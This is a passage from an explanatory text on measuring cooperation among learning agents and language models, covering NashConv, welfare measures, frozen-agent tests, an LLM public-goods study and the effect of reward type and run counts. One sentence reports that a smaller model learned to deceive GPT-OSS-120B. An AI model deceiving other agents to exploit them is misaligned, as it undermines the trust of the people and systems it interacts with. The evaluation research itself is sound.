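Researchers usually call this exploitability when there are two players. The table compares it with the payoffs in the ten-round dilemma. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which earns 32.

| Pair | Total payoff | Lower payoff | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unconditional cooperators | 60 | 30 | 40 |
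| Two tit-for-tat players | 60 | 30 | 4 |
| Cooperator and defector | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat player and defector | 23 | 9 | 19 |
| Two defectors | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The two defectors have a NashConv of zero, the best possible, and the lowest total payoff, so a low NashConv doesn't mean the players do well. Marris and colleagues saw a similar difference between closeness to equilibrium and payoff when they kept eight policies per player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with random ones. In a game that was not zero-sum, selection by deviation ratings moved the population closer to equilibrium, while selection by average payoff did not. Average payoffs fell by about the same amount under both methods.

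Agents in equilibrium with their own partners may also do badly with agents they didn't train with. In the concert game, every trained pair has a NashConv of zero, yet half of the pairs formed from different runs fail to meet. Even in two-player poker, which is purely competitive, NashConv doesn't predict how well an agent will do against a particular opponent. In their work on policy-space response oracles, Lanctot and colleagues compared their algorithms with neural fictitious self-play, which trains against an average of past behaviour. Neural fictitious self-play eventually reached lower exploitability, but their own algorithms won more from a fixed set of poker programs, probably because they had learned to recognise and exploit opponents' weaknesses.

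### Welfare and the frozen-agent test

Welfare measures, which are based on what the players earn together, can also be misleading. A cooperator and a defector earn 83% of the maximum total payoff, although the cooperator earns nothing. This inequality shows up in the lower of the two payoffs. But neither measure distinguishes two unconditional cooperators from two tit-for-tat players, because neither depends on what would happen if someone tried to exploit them.

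Testers can check this by freezing a trained agent and training a new one against it. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then search for a best response. If the search succeeds in the ten-round dilemma, the payoffs are:

| Frozen agent | New agent's payoff | Frozen agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 50 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 32 | 27 |
| Always-defect | 10 | 10 |

Both columns are necessary because always-defect would look the safest if we judged only by how little the new agent earns. Tit-for-tat earns far more for itself because it makes cooperation worthwhile for the new agent.

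In practice, the test can reveal a weakness but can't rule one out, since a different algorithm or longer training might succeed where the first attempt failed. It revealed one in GPT-OSS-120B, which a much smaller model learned to deceive. Welfare measures and frozen-agent tests measure different things, so a developer who needs agents to cooperate without being easy to exploit has to use both.

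### Five language models and a shared risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) combines several of these measures in a study of language models. In its game, six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds a player can pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the final total is below 120, everyone loses their remaining savings with probability p. The group's expected payoff is highest when nobody contributes if p is below 0.5, and when contributions total exactly 120 if p is above 0.5. The best possible average payoff per player is therefore the larger of 40(1 − p) and 20.

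Copies of each model played together at 11 levels of risk from 0 to 1, with ten games at each level:

| Model | Games that reached the target | Expected payoff per player | Share of best payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 19.2 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 18.9 | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 10.9 | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 5.0 | 80% |

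Gemini and Grok had equal success rates, but Grok kept contributing after its group had reached the target, so it ended up with a quarter of Gemini's payoff. Qwen contributed steadily but usually stopped in the last round, just before the pool was full.

Groups of six Gemini agents never missed the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude or Grok agents could usually make up the shortfall because they contributed more than necessary.

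Huynh and colleagues then used the payoffs to calculate which model would spread if agents tended to copy those that earned more. Their evolutionary method is much like the one behind α-Rank. At p = 0.1, Qwen prevailed. At p = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Qwen prevailed in a population of six, which forms a single group, but Gemini prevailed in a population of 30, whose members play in randomly mixed groups. The switch to Gemini occurred at a population of only seven or eight agents.

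Within one group, all players face the same pool and the same risk, so whoever contributes less earns more than the others, even if the group fails. In a population of six, selection therefore favours low contributors, which harms the group. At p = 0.9, selection led to a predicted success rate of 47%, compared with 76% if the model were chosen at random. In a larger population, an agent's payoff also depends on how often its groups succeed, relative to groups it isn't in.

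The winners stayed the same when Huynh and colleagues resampled the games or strengthened selection, but changed when they weakened selection or removed one of the models. All the mixed games also used the same prompt, which never stated the player's goal. So these results do not show which of the five models is best, even for this game.

### When the reward changes the ranking

Rankings of learning algorithms can also change with the reward used for training. *Coopetition-Gym v1*, from May 2026, compares 16 algorithms in 20 environments under three types of reward. With a private reward, each agent learns from its own payoff. With an integrated reward, it also receives a weighted share of its partners' payoffs. In an environment based on a joint venture between Sony and Samsung, for example, Sony weights Samsung's payoff by 0.86, and Samsung weights Sony's by 0.64. With a cooperative reward,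 all agents learn from the average payoff.

In 11 of the 20 environments, changing the reward from private to integrated changed whether independent learning or centralised training did better. In an environment based on Apple's app store, the best independent algorithm did 8.1% better than the best centralised one with private rewards, but 1.7% worse with integrated rewards and 3.5% worse with cooperative ones. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Still, a developer whose agents will each serve a different company shouldn't choose an algorithm from a ranking based on shared rewards.

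Some algorithms failed completely under one type of reward but not another. In a six-agent environment, MADDPG's training broke down in all 13 runs with integrated rewards and in none with private rewards. In a shorter experiment where learning updates began earlier, it broke down under all three reward types, so the reward was not the only cause.

### How many runs are enough

The number of training runs varies widely between the studies discussed so far. The first Melting Pot baselines used one run per algorithm and environment, Piche and colleagues used eight, and Weis and colleagues ten. Calvano and colleagues could run 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings because their pricing algorithms used small tables instead of neural networks.

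A few runs can miss an outcome. If one run in ten ends in persistent defection, three runs with different seeds have a 73% chance of missing it. Ten runs have a 35% chance, and it takes 29 to bring the chance below 5%. Even when every outcome appears, its frequency remains uncertain. The crew won by voting in three of the ten Hidden Agenda runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%.

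Coopetition-Gym began with seven seeds and later added at least three more. With the extra seeds, the average returns of four algorithms in one environment fell by 59% to 93%. The individual returns seemed to form a low group and a high group with nothing in between. A statistical test for more than one cluster supported this for two of the algorithms, but not for a third whose results looked similar. However, the test combined runs with different types of reward to get 16 results per algorithm, and combining them could itself have produced separate clusters.

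Confidence intervals help readers judge such differences. Coopetition-Gym reports 95% bootstrap intervals, which come from recalculating a result many times on random resamples of the data. In its reciprocity environments, the best centralised algorithm led independent learning by 2.9%, but the interval ran from a 6.8% lead for centralised training to a 1.5% lead for independent learning, so the data don't show which was better.

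Huynh and colleagues also report 95% bootstrap intervals, based on ten games per condition, and warn that an interval of zero width doesn't prove that a model always behaves the same way. If all ten games succeed, every resample has a success rate of 100%, so the interval has zero width. But a model with a true success rate of 74% would still succeed in all ten games about 5% of the time.

An interval also covers only the kind of variation that the researchers sampled. They can measure one trained agent's average precisely by running thousands of test games, but those games don't show what another training run would produce. To estimate that, the researchers have to repeat the training and treat each run as one observation.

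Huynh and colleagues recommend that future evaluations vary the incentives and the partners, include mixed groups, and compare individual payoffs with the best result the group could have achieved. Coopetition-Gym recommends testing for separate clusters before claiming that they exist. It also marks failed runs in its tables instead of leaving them out, because an algorithm that often fails could otherwise rank highly based on its few remaining runs.
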